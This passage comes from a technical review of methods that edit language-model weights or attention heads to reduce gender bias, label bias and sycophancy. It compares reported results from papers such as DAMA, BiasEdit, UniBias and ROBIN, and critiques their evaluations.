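| After training on sycophantic answers | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| After training on the opposite | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Original minus the sycophantic change (0.5, 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Original minus half of w = (0.0, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Both subtractions reduce agreement to 0.6. Subtracting a single fine-tune also makes the model less brief, but the contrastive version avoids this because the shared change of 0.5 cancels out.

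The cancellation depends on how closely the two training runs match. If the second run had been longer and moved briefness to 2.7, w would be (−0.2, 0.8), and the edited model would end up at (2.1, 0.6). Any other difference between the two sets of answers also stays in w. If the sycophantic answers are warmer in tone, the edit will make the model colder as well as less sycophantic.

#### Results on sycophancy

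*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to build such a vector from very narrow data. A model answers simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for sycophancy or its opposite. A separate copy of the model then trains on each set of answers with the system prompt removed, so that it learns the behaviour rather than how to follow the instruction. The training uses LoRA and stops where the loss on held-out examples is lowest. The resulting vector can also steer models later fine-tuned from the original, which would be a case of copying an edit.

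The main comparison is with activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream as the model generates text. Activation steering was weak on sycophancy questions that differed a lot from the training data. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone.

A second experiment used problems about greatest common divisors in which the user suggested an answer. The suggestion was always right during training, which encouraged the model to agree with the user, but always wrong in the test. Weight steering again corrected this bias better than activation steering.

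The comparison covers only one kind of activation steering in detail, and the tests for side effects used only narrow multiple-choice questions. An informal replication in the post's comments, on a different trait, ranked weight steering above a carefully written prompt but below eight methods that alter activations. It seems to have compared results from models of different sizes, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

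*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the two approaches can behave differently. A simplified layer takes x and returns x + WF(x), where F(x) is the neuron activations and W is the output matrix. Changing W alters only WF(x). Activation steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it must treat x and WF(x) the same way. Each approach can therefore produce changes that the other can't, but this doesn't imply that weight steering is always better.

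Narrow training data may also capture only one kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built separate activation-steering vectors for agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. In a Llama model, the opinion vector could shift sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, but the fact vector shifted it by only 19. The two vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.11). In a Gemma model, they pointed in similar directions (0.84), and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. Weight vectors may behave differently, but anyone who builds one from factual questions should test it on opinions too.

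### Changing only the weights that differ

Lutz, Choenni and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, also start from two opposed models but change only a small selection of weights. They took sentences from Wikipedia that contain one gendered word and one stereotyped attribute, such as "programming". They made two copies of this text, swapping the gendered words where necessary so that every sentence was stereotyped in one copy and anti-stereotyped in the other. They added neutral sentences to both and fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each.

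The next step is pruning, which sets weights to zero. Lutz and colleagues fine-tune a model, prune the 10% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their earlier values and repeat. They accept the pruned model if further fine-tuning brings it to within 5% of the full model's performance. At every level of pruning they tried, up to 40%, less than 0.5% of the weights were pruned in only one of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped models.

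These few weights are the ones they edit. They also tried a second way of choosing, which takes the weights that both models keep but whose values differ most. Both selections fell mainly in the last layers, particularly in the output matrices of attention. The edit moves the chosen weights towards or away from those of the other model, the reference:

θ′ = θ + α(θ_reference − θ) for the selected weights, and θ′ = θ for the rest

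Lutz and colleagues illustrate this with a weight of 4 whose counterpart in the reference model is 0.4. At α = 0.5 the weight becomes 2.2, halfway between the two. At α = 2 it becomes −3.2, which is as far below 0.4 as 4 is above it. A negative α moves the weight away from the reference.

With α = 2, editing the stereotyped model completely removed its bias as measured by WEAT, a test like SEAT that uses single words. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect. This is a weak control for edits that move weights towards the reference, because a random weight probably has almost the same value in both models, so moving it changes very little. Setting random weights to zero is a better control, and that didn't change the bias much either.

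The bias in this experiment was also partly artificial. The two fine-tuned models were far apart on WEAT (0.93 and −0.75), which uses many of the words that Lutz and colleagues had manipulated, but close on SS (61.0 and 58.9). By SS, even the anti-stereotyped model preferred stereotypes, so the experiment is better evidence about removing a bias that training had just added than about the stereotypes BERT already had.

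A more realistic test used a neutral model trained on separate Wikipedia text. Moving its weights away from the stereotyped reference, with α = −2, removed the bias as measured by WEAT. Using the anti-stereotyped reference gave inconsistent results. All these experiments used BERT.

#### Combining a mask with weight steering

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) combined both ideas to make models refuse harmful requests. They first scored each MLP output channel by how much it contributed to refusing rather than complying, and selected the top 15–20%, which contain under 5% of the model's parameters. They then trained two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, letting only the selected weights change, and added a multiple of the difference between the copies' weights to the original weights. They chose this multiple separately for each model and type of request, from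 values between 0.1 and 3, so each result comes from an edit tuned for that case.

These are the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests about crime:

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| Activation steering | 84.6 | 25.0 |
| Conditional activation steering | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Weight steering, all MLP output matrices | 86.0 | 15.4 |
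| Weight steering, selected channels only | 83.6 | 2.6 |

Models edited with either kind of weight steering refused fewer harmless requests than those using plain activation steering, and selecting the channels helped a lot. Conditional activation steering, which acts only when a classifier flags the prompt, did about equally well on this model but was much less reliable on some others.

Selecting channels didn't consistently help either. On sexual content, the same Llama model refused 7.2% of harmless requests with the selection and 3.8% without it, while it refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. Refusal is a different problem from bias, but studies of bias edits should make the same comparison with unselected weights.

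### When an edit is just a small fine-tune

The methods need different data and leave different traces in the model.

| Method | Data it needs | What it leaves in the model |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions of each sentence to train the editor; only the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions to compute an edit | New MLP output matrices in a few layers |
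| Bias Vector | Stereotyped sentences | Small changes throughout, except in layer normalisation |
| Contrastive weight steering | Answers that show the bias and answers that show its opposite | A low-rank change to each matrix that LoRA covers |
| Local contrastive editing | Two versions of the same text with gendered words exchanged | A pruned model with a small share of its weights moved |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Examples of the wanted behaviour | Changes to any weight that reduces the error |

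Removing the restriction on which weights may change is one way to test whether a method is more than a restricted fine-tune. If local contrastive editing selected every weight and used α = 1, it would produce the reference model, which came from ordinary fine-tuning. With a smaller selection, it copies part of that fine-tune, so it is an edit only in the sense that it changes few weights.

The same is true of a method for reducing sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2 models. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from the model's internal features and used it to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in the layers they examined. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning on non-sycophantic answers, except that they updated only the selected neurons' weights.

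On a set of questions about language research, their edited 2-billion-parameter model chose the sycophantic answer 50.00% of the time, down from 91.26%. Fine-tuning on synthetic data without selecting neurons gave 49.25%, so selecting neurons made no visible difference to this score. Each question has two options, so a model that ignored the question would also score 50%, and O'Brien and colleagues would need to swap the order of the options to rule that out. On Syco-Bench's four measures of sycophancy, the edited model copied the user's position less but got worse on the other three, including how readily it accepted delusional statements.

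BiasEdit is different in kind because a trained editor computes its weight change in one step, and would do so even if BiasEdit could alter every weight. Bias Vector and contrastive weight steering may change as many weights as fine-tuning does, but they let a developer choose the direction and strength of the change after training, so the developer can try several values of λ without training again.

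A specialised procedure isn't necessarily better than a restricted fine-tune. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation for correcting facts to flaws in earlier implementations. Its corrected version, which trains only selected parts of a model, outperformed leading editing methods and handled 100,000 edits. Those edits were to facts. A comparable test for bias would use the same training sentences for BiasEdit and a restricted fine-tune, let both change the same three matrices in GPT-2 Medium, and score a single saved model from each on new sentences.

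The number of altered weights is also a poor predictor of how much behaviour will change, as Li and Gao showed by editing a single row in GPT-2 Small.

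## Editing attention heads

Li and Gao also tried to correct anchored bias through GPT-2's attention heads. Their fix worked for one head in GPT-2 Medium on one set of questions and did almost nothing elsewhere. It also requires knowing the right answer and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Later methods switch heads off, weaken them or remove a few directions from their output, and a developer could save any of these changes in the model. The evidence that these methods reduce bias is mixed.

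### The parts of a head

At token position i, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

head output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ = xⱼW_V W_O

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the stream vector at position j. The head's value matrix W_V turns xⱼ into a shorter vector, with 64 entries in GPT-2 Small, and its output matrix W_O turns that shorter vector back into a vector with 768 entries. A layer's attention output is the sum over its heads, so an edit can change one head and leave the others alone.

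The shares aᵢⱼ come from the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, set both matrices to zero in selected heads. Every position then gets the same score, apart from any constant terms, so the head spreads its attention evenly. The edit lasts, but it doesn't let anyone choose where the head attends on a particular prompt.

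An attention head's output depends on W_V and W_O. Setting all of the head's rows in the layer's output matrix to zero removes its contribution.

### Swapping attention in GPT-2

To find the heads that favour "A", Li and Gao used the same logit-lens comparison as for the MLPs. Two heads stood out in each model. In GPT-2 Small, they were layer 8 head 1 and layer 10 head 8. On one of the Lisa and Rachel questions, both heads attended more to "A" than to "B".

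The fix exchanges the two shares. If the head gives a share a to the letter "A" and b to the right letter, its output changes by

(a − b)(w_right − w_A)

The formula in the paper swaps the weighted vectors instead of the attention weights. That swap would have no effect, because the head adds the vectors and their order doesn't change the sum. The text describes swapping attention weights, and some answers did change, so the code probably swaps the weights.

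These are the accuracies on the larger part of each question set, where the unedited models score 0%:

| Model | Head | Lisa and Rachel (2 options) | Logic puzzles (3) | Years (4) | ARC-Challenge (4) | CommonsenseQA (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Layer 8 head 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small | Layer 10 head 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | Layer 18 head 12 | 92.5 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
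| Medium | Layer 20 head 5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large | Layer 23 head 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Large | Layer 30 head 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XL | Layer 31 head 9 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| XL | Layer 34 head 14 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The results on the smaller part are similar. GPT-2 Medium got 88 of 97 Lisa and Rachel questions right (90.7%), and GPT-2 Small's only success was one ARC-Challenge question out of 49.

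Even the 92.5% result doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium had learned the answers, because B is always right in that set and the swap always moves attention from "A" to "B". In the other sets, the swap needs the correct letter as an input, so it is a run-time intervention that uses the answer key, and it still mostly failed.

Li and Gao conclude that MLPs matter more than attention heads for anchored bias, but their two fixes differ greatly in strength. The MLP edit adds eight times the right letter's unembedding vector to a row, while the swap can only redistribute attention the head already gives. If a head gives 30% of its attention to "A" and 20% to "B", the swap moves only 10 percentage points. It would be fairer to zero each component in turn and count how often the model still answers "A".

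### Zeroing whole heads

Several methods for social bias score every head and set the output of the highest-scoring ones to zero. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested the approach of one such method, DiffHeads, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were asked to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Choosing a group counted as unfair, and declining counted as fair. Alam scored the heads separately on the two kinds of answer and selected those in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, which gave ten heads in each model.

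None of the selections of heads Alam tested reduced the share of unfair answers. In Qwen, zeroing one selection raised the share from 76.2% to about 77.5%. One selection in Llama seemed to lower it by 12.7 points, but 31% of the edited model's answers could not be classified, so Alam excluded that result as damage to the model. Random sets of heads from the same layers gave rates between 64.1% and 100%, so a tester can learn very little from a comparison with a single random set.

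The method was able to detect an effect. When Alam zeroed the heads that scored highly only for fair answers, the models largely stopped declining to choose.

It is also unclear what the head score measures. In Qwen, it correlated so strongly with a score based on response length (−0.95) that it seemed to track length. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. Prompt style explained 64% of the variation across all answers. Nearly every unfair brief answer named a group and nearly every fair one didn't, so the score can't separate bias from mentioning a group.

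Alam ran compressed versions of the models and used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original DiffHeads work. The negative result is strong evidence against relying on such a selection without testing it, but because of these differences, it doesn't prove that DiffHeads failed in its original setting.

### Masking components that give the same push on every input

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, use a stricter selection rule. Their method covers both attention heads and MLP value vectors, and deals with bias towards particular labels, such as "positive" over "negative" or "A" over "B". It runs the model on a set of unlabelled examples and masks any component that meets three criteria:

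1. **Relatedness:** its output gives the labels high logits in total, so it has something to do with choosing a label.
2. **Bias:** it gives some labels higher logits than others.
3. **Low variance:** its contribution hardly changes between examples with different right answers.

The third criterion distinguishes a bias from useful information. For MLP vectors, Zhou and colleagues measure it by dividing the standard deviation of the neuron's activation by its mean. If one neuron fires at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three examples and another at 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0, both average 2, but the ratio is 0.04 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The first neuron gives nearly the same push whatever the question is, so masking it is less likely to remove an ability to answer.

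The printed formula for bias adds up each label's difference from the average over all labels, which always gives zero unless one takes absolute values or squares. The printed formula for variance gives a negative ratio if the mean activation is negative, as it can be in Llama-2, and a negative ratio always passes because it is below any positive threshold. The code may handle both cases correctly.

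In Llama-2 7B, Zhou and colleagues found that layer 16 head 29 gave more attention to the last worked example in the prompt, even when they reversed the order of the examples. Head 19 in the same layer divided its attention almost evenly, but usually gave slightly more to the example with the right label. Choosing the label of the example that head 19 attended to most would have classified 35 of 40 test cases correctly, so switching off the whole layer would have removed useful information along with the bias.

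On ARC questions, the same model was biased towards the letter "A" regardless of the input, and one attention head favoured the first option even when the options changed places. The two biases add up because A normally labels the first option. Li and Gao's experiments couldn't distinguish between them in GPT-2.

Zhou and colleagues report that UniBias improves accuracy across 12 datasets and makes models less sensitive to the choice of examples, their order and the prompt's format. They present it as a method for use during inference, but masking a component on every input is the same as setting its output weights to zero, so the change could be saved in the model's weights. UniBias differs from DiffHeads mainly in how it selects components. Its selection depends on a task's labels and on thresholds found by grid search, so a component masked for one task may be useful in another. Zheng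 and colleagues, who re-ran UniBias in 2026, also warn that masking heads can remove useful features.

### Weakening heads instead of removing them

Soft pruning multiplies a head's weights by a number below one. Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, apply it to heads that they associate with social stereotypes:

W ← (1 − α)W for W_Q, W_K and W_V

This edit changes the model's weights and affects the head in two ways. Scaling W_V reduces the head's output, by half at α = 0.5. Scaling both W_Q and W_K multiplies its attention scores by (1 − α)², which makes its attention less selective. At α = 0.5, a token that scored 4 above another now scores only 1 above it, so the head gives it 2.7 times as much attention as the other token, down from about 55 times.

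To choose heads, Hossain and colleagues compare the model's answer probabilities with and without the context of a BBQ question:

CI = Σ P_full × log(P_full / P_question)

The sum runs over the three options. P_full is an option's probability given the context and question, and P_question is its probability given the question alone. The method then selects heads whose strongest attention weight correlates with this context-influence score across questions.

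The score measures how far the context moves the answer, and the context often should move it. Suppose a model gives each of the three options a probability of one third without the context. If the context raises the stereotyped option to 0.8 and leaves the others at 0.1 each, CI is 0.46. CI is also 0.46 if the context instead raises "unknown" to 0.8, even when "unknown" is the right answer.

The attention measure also has a problem, because the first token in these models can attend only to itself. The largest weight in every head's pattern is therefore always 1 and can't correlate with anything. The code presumably leaves out the first token or uses a different measure. Hossain and colleagues also combine the behaviour of heads with the same number across layers, although head 12 in one layer has no particular relation to head 12 in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 query heads share eight sets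 of keys and values, so scaling one head's W_K and W_V would also change the three other heads that share them.

The strength of the edit is also ambiguous. The paper lists factors of 0.3–0.5 for the most strongly correlated heads and 0.7–0.9 for weakly correlated ones, but describes the edit as weakening the strongly correlated heads most. These descriptions are consistent only if each factor is the share of the weights that remains.

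Hossain and colleagues tested soft pruning with and without a short round of fine-tuning. In the table, lower BBQ scores and higher MMLU scores are better.

| Model | BBQ: original | BBQ: fine-tuning only | BBQ: pruning only | BBQ: both | MMLU: original | MMLU: pruning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
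| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Aya 8B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Pruning alone did better than fine-tuning alone on every model. On StereoSet, which was reserved for testing, pruning alone reduced the bias score of LLaMA 3.2-3B from 0.65 to 0.53.

But the bias score is the share of answers that differ from the correct, unstereotyped one. With three options, random guessing scores 0.67, so all three LLaMA models did worse than guessing before the edit. A model can lower this score by getting better at multiple-choice questions in general. The MMLU results suggest this happened, since weakening a few heads can't add knowledge.

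There is no direct comparison with zeroing, because α stays below 1. The closest results come from weakening single heads at α = 0.9. Weakening head 0 raised LLaMA 3.2-3B's BBQ score from 0.68 to 0.70 and lowered its MMLU score from 0.51 to 0.44. For head 3, Hossain and colleagues report less bias and no loss of reasoning ability.

### Removing four directions from a head

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that one head may pack several kinds of information into a shared space, which is a reason to remove particular directions and keep the rest. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, does this in two stages with a method called ROBIN.

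ROBIN's first stage ranks the heads. It takes pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns and measures, for each sentence, how sensitive the model's prediction of the pronoun is to each head's attention weights. For each head, it averages these sensitivities and, separately, their squares, then puts both averages on a common scale and adds them. The squares give more weight to heads that respond strongly to only a few sentences. The sum doesn't compare the two sentences in a pair, so a head that correctly tracks whom a pronoun refers to can rank as highly as one that carries a stereotype.

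In the second stage, ROBIN records each selected head's output at the pronouns in both sentences of a pair and subtracts one output from the other. It does this for up to 400 pairs and uses singular value decomposition to find the four directions in which the differences are largest. From then on, it removes those directions from the head's output at every token.

Jahan tested the method on BERT, GPT-2 and smaller "distilled" versions of both, editing 20 heads in each. For comparison, Jahan also zeroed the 20 heads with the highest average sensitivity. The bias measure is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points, rather than the accuracy gap used in the DAMA tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The BERT and GPT-2 perplexity figures are not comparable with each other.

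| Model | Gap: original | Gap: zeroing | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

ROBIN damaged text prediction much less than zeroing did in all four models. Zeroing reduced the gap more in the two distilled models, and ROBIN reduced it slightly more in the other two. The two rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so most of the difference in damage probably comes from how the methods edit the heads rather than which heads they choose. Removing four random directions from the same heads would show whether the estimated directions matter, but Jahan doesn't report that test.

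The gap can also shrink without any change in preference. If a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, the gap is 20 points. If an edit halves both, the gap falls to 10 points, although "he" is still three times as likely. Halving both probabilities wouldn't affect the stereotype score. In the experiments, that score moved slightly further from 50 in all four models, for example from 60.2 to 61.7 in GPT-2. Jahan regards the score as unreliable and bases the main claim on the gap.

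ROBIN may also take its directions from the wrong position in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. These models predict a pronoun from the position before it, and the two sentences are identical up to the first pronoun. ROBIN compares head outputs at the pronoun itself, so they reflect how a head represents a pronoun it has already received, which may differ from how it helps to predict one.

Jahan acknowledges using the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Jahan chose four directions based on a pilot on BERT and kept that number for the other three models.

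### Saving the projection in the weights

ROBIN works at run time, but the same change can be made permanent. Let z be the head's output before it passes through W_O, written as a row of 64 numbers, and let V be the matrix whose four rows are the directions to remove. These rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. ROBIN replaces z with

z′ = z − zVᵀV = z(I − VᵀV)

The head then adds z′W_O to the stream. Substituting for z′ gives

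z′W_O = z(I − VᵀV)W_O = zW_O′, where W_O′ = (I − VᵀV)W_O

So a developer can calculate W_O′ once, save it in place of W_O and delete the extra code. Apart from rounding, the edited model will behave identically to the one with the extra code on every input. This would also eliminate the 7–11% that ROBIN adds to running time when it modifies 20 heads.

If V contained only the direction for the first of the 64 numbers, the formula would set the first row of W_O to zero and leave the other rows unchanged. If V covered all 64 dimensions, the formula would set every row to zero, which is the same as zeroing the head.

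One could apply the projection to W_V instead, since attention only takes a weighted average of the value vectors. W_O is safer to edit in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where several heads share one W_V.

Li and Gao's swap has no such equivalent, because it depends on which option is labelled correct. If someone runs the same prompt twice, labelling B correct the first time and C the second, the swap moves attention to a different letter each time and so can produce two different outputs. A model with fixed weights and no other input computes the same logits for the same prompt, so no choice of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O can reproduce both. A saved edit could make a head attend less to the first option in general, but it would have to work without the correct label as an input.

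### Is the bias in the MLPs or the heads?

Limisiewicz and colleagues think attention mostly passes on bias from the MLPs, which is plausible because the vector a head copies from a profession word already includes the output of earlier MLPs. Heads could still be a good place to intervene, since only attention can carry information from "nurse" to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. Blocking that route could remove the stereotype from the answer even if an MLP produced it.

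The results for Llama-2 7B suggest that which component to edit depends on the kind of bias. An MLP can favour the letter "A" on any input, without information from elsewhere in the prompt. A preference for the first option or the last example requires information about their positions in the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues traced these preferences to particular attention heads.

Hossain and colleagues say they edited heads because their attempts to edit MLPs made the models unstable. That instability is weak evidence about where the bias originates, and neither they nor Jahan compared a head edit with an MLP edit of similar strength. Such a comparison would use one model and one bias, choose the components on separate data, and strengthen each edit until both worsened text prediction by the same amount. The better place to edit would be the one where the edit left less bias in the model.

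## What else changes when the weights are edited

An edit to a model's weights almost always changes more than the bias it targets. Many side effects are modest, but some are larger than the papers' summaries suggest. For example, DAMA's edit to remove gender stereotypes also stopped LLaMA 7B from predicting "he" in a sentence about a boy.

### Why an edit reaches beyond its target

A value vector affects every input on which its neuron fires. In an invented example, a neuron fires at 2 at the end of a quiz prompt and at 3 after "Her essay was excellent, so the teacher gave it an". Its value vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the unembedding vector of "A", so the neuron adds 3 to the logit of "A" in the quiz, where favouring "A" is a bias, and 4.5 after the essay sentence, where "A" is a good continuation. Setting the vector to zero removes both additions, which would lower the probability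 of "A" after the essay sentence from, say, 60% to 1.6%.

Changing the neuron's value vector can't remove its push towards "A" on the quiz while keeping it on the essay. The push is the neuron's activation times u_A · v, so a value vector that makes it zero on one prompt also makes it zero on the other. An editor would have to change the key vector so that the neuron fires on only one of the two prompts, or edit another component.

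The rows that Li and Gao rewrote show the same problem. One of them, in GPT-2 Medium, mainly promoted "first", "1", "Firstly" and "begin" before the edit. Its top tokens are now capital letters such as "C", "B" and "D", so the row has probably lost whatever it contributed to text about order and sequence.

Directions can also overlap, because a model probably represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Projecting out one direction shortens any other that isn't at right angles to it. If the directions for a gender stereotype and for factual gender have a cosine similarity of 0.8, projecting out the first leaves the second with only 60% of its length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

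Editing a layer also changes the outputs of later layers, because they receive the altered residual stream as input. Using BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues found that editing the first three layers damaged language modelling more than editing the last three, especially in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They suggest that changes in early layers spread through the network and may grow as they do.

The effects of repeated edits add up. Suppose each edit shifts a layer's output vector on an unrelated input by 1% of the vector's length. After 100 edits, the total shift is about 10% if the shifts point in random directions, and 100% if they all point the same way.

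### The costs of three edits

The table gives scores before and after each edit. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for everything else. The legitimate gender signal is the coefficient a_f, which measures how strongly a word's actual meaning affects the pronoun.

| DAMA | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate gender signal, a_f | 0.320 → 0.038 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 0.316 → 0.251 |
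| WinoBias accuracy (%) | 59.1 → 57.3 | 70.5 → 66.4 | 71.0 → 63.7 | 73.3 → 71.1 |
| Perplexity | 26.1 → 28.9 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 20.1 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 69.1 → 68.3 | 70.6 → 70.3 | 72.9 → 71.6 | 73.9 → 67.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 42.2 → 41.8 | 44.9 → 44.7 | 47.4 → 45.2 | 44.5 → 40.5 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 57.2 → 56.2 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 59.6 → 57.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 30.3 → 30.8 | 43.3 → 43.5 | 55.7 → 56.1 | not tested |
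| **BiasEdit** | **GPT-2 Medium** | **Gemma-2B** | **Mistral-7B** | **Llama3-8B** |
| LMS, gender | 93.4 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 | 93.6 → 84.8 | 95.8 → 82.4 |
| LMS, race | 92.3 → 87.2 | 94.3 → 89.9 | 89.8 → 81.2 | 92.5 → 80.7 |
| LMS, religion | 90.5 → 88.5 | 93.4 → 88.0 | 88.9 → 88.8 | 91.3 → 81.3 |
| BoolQ (%) | 55.0 → 55.4 | 62.0 → 61.9 | 64.3 → 62.9 | 70.0 → 65.2 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 40.4 → 40.6 | 46.8 → 46.5 | 84.2 → 82.9 | 80.8 → 78.9 |
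| **Row edit in GPT-2** | **Small** | **Medium** | **Large** | **XL** |
| Original name task, after the edit (%) | 85.8 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 78.8 |
| Original year task, after the edit (%) | 96.1 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Question answering roughly held up in the 13B model after editing with DAMA, but the 65B model's ARC-Easy score fell by 6.2 points. Limisiewicz and colleagues' statement that perplexity and downstream performance "do not deteriorate and even slightly improve for some settings" is therefore not true of question answering in the 65B model. ARC-Easy has 2,376 questions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.3 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the edit may be the reason, since DAMA removed a quarter of the dimensions from each edited MLP's output in the 65B model, compared with a sixteenth in the 7B model.

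DAMA still harmed the model's general performance much less than fine-tuning with LoRA did. In LLaMA 7B, LoRA raised perplexity from 26.1 to 51.1 and lowered the OpenBookQA score from 57.2% to 45.6%.

Xu and colleagues claim that BiasEdit has "little to no impact" on language modelling and general abilities. The benchmark scores support this less well for Llama3-8B than for the three other models. Llama3-8B lost 4.8 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The drop in its language modelling score (LMS) is also larger than it looks, because the model preferred the meaningless sentence about four times as often after the edit, in 17.6% of the gender comparisons, up from 4.2%.

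These declines would have been far worse without BiasEdit's retention loss. When Xu and colleagues left it out, GPT-2 Medium's LMS fell to 32 for race and 29 for religion, well below the 50 expected from random choice, so the model usually gave a meaningless sentence a higher probability than a meaningful one. The retention loss protects only the meaningless sentence, so a further remedy would be to keep the average log probability of the two meaningful sentences at its original value. The edit could still make their two probabilities equal.

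Li and Gao tested their edited models on the original versions of two tasks, in which the model completes a sentence with a name or a year instead of choosing a letter. They acknowledge that the edit harms performance but say the damage isn't serious. Their text gives no accuracies for the unedited models, so the averages in the table don't show how much accuracy the models lost. Neither task tests the beginnings of sentences, which row 1853 in GPT-2 Small probably helped produce.

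### When the removed cue was useful

The largest loss in the table is LLaMA 7B's legitimate gender signal, which fell by 88%. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% in the original model to 9% in the edited model, whose most likely next word was "of".

In the larger models, DAMA removed less of both signals, and it reduced the effect of stereotypes only slightly more than the legitimate signal. The effect of stereotypes fell by 45% and the legitimate signal by 37% in the 13B model, by 60% and 50% in the 30B model, and by 26% and 21% in the 65B model.

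WinoBias accuracy also fell in every model. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the stereotype had been helping the models answer many questions correctly. If that were the whole explanation, accuracy should fall on sentences that fit the stereotype and rise on those that contradict it. Assuming the two halves of the test are equal in size, accuracy on the contradicting sentences rose by 2–3 points in the 7B and 65B models, as expected, but fell by about 2 points in the 13B model and from 53.0% to about 50.4% in the 30B model. In those two models, the edit must also have damaged something that helps them work out whom a pronoun refers to.

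#### Keeping factual gender

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), a follow-up to DAMA by the same team, introduced 2DAMA to try to fix this. The method uses two sets of prompts, one with 219 professions that have a stereotype but no factual gender, and one with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It replaces DAMA's partial least squares with LEACE, which finds the smallest change to a vector that removes its correlation with a chosen signal. 2DAMA then compares how strongly each direction is related to the stereotype and to factual gender, and keeps those related strongly enough to factual gender.

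A theorem in the paper shows that removing the stereotype leaves the correlation with factual gender intact if the two signals lie in directions at right angles to each other and are independent once the layer's vector is known. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that real signals are unlikely to be independent in this sense, so 2DAMA uses a threshold instead and has no such guarantee. Anyone reimplementing the method may also want to check the code, because the printed rule seems to reverse the two signals and remove directions more strongly related to factual gender.

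The next table shows how much of each signal the three versions removed. Ideally, the first number would be 100% and the second 0%.

| Model | DAMA: stereotype / factual | DAMA with LEACE: stereotype / factual | 2DAMA: stereotype / factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% / 34% | 50% / 45% | 45% / 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% / 50% | 60% / 51% | 51% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% / 73% | 68% / 53% | 47% / 37% |

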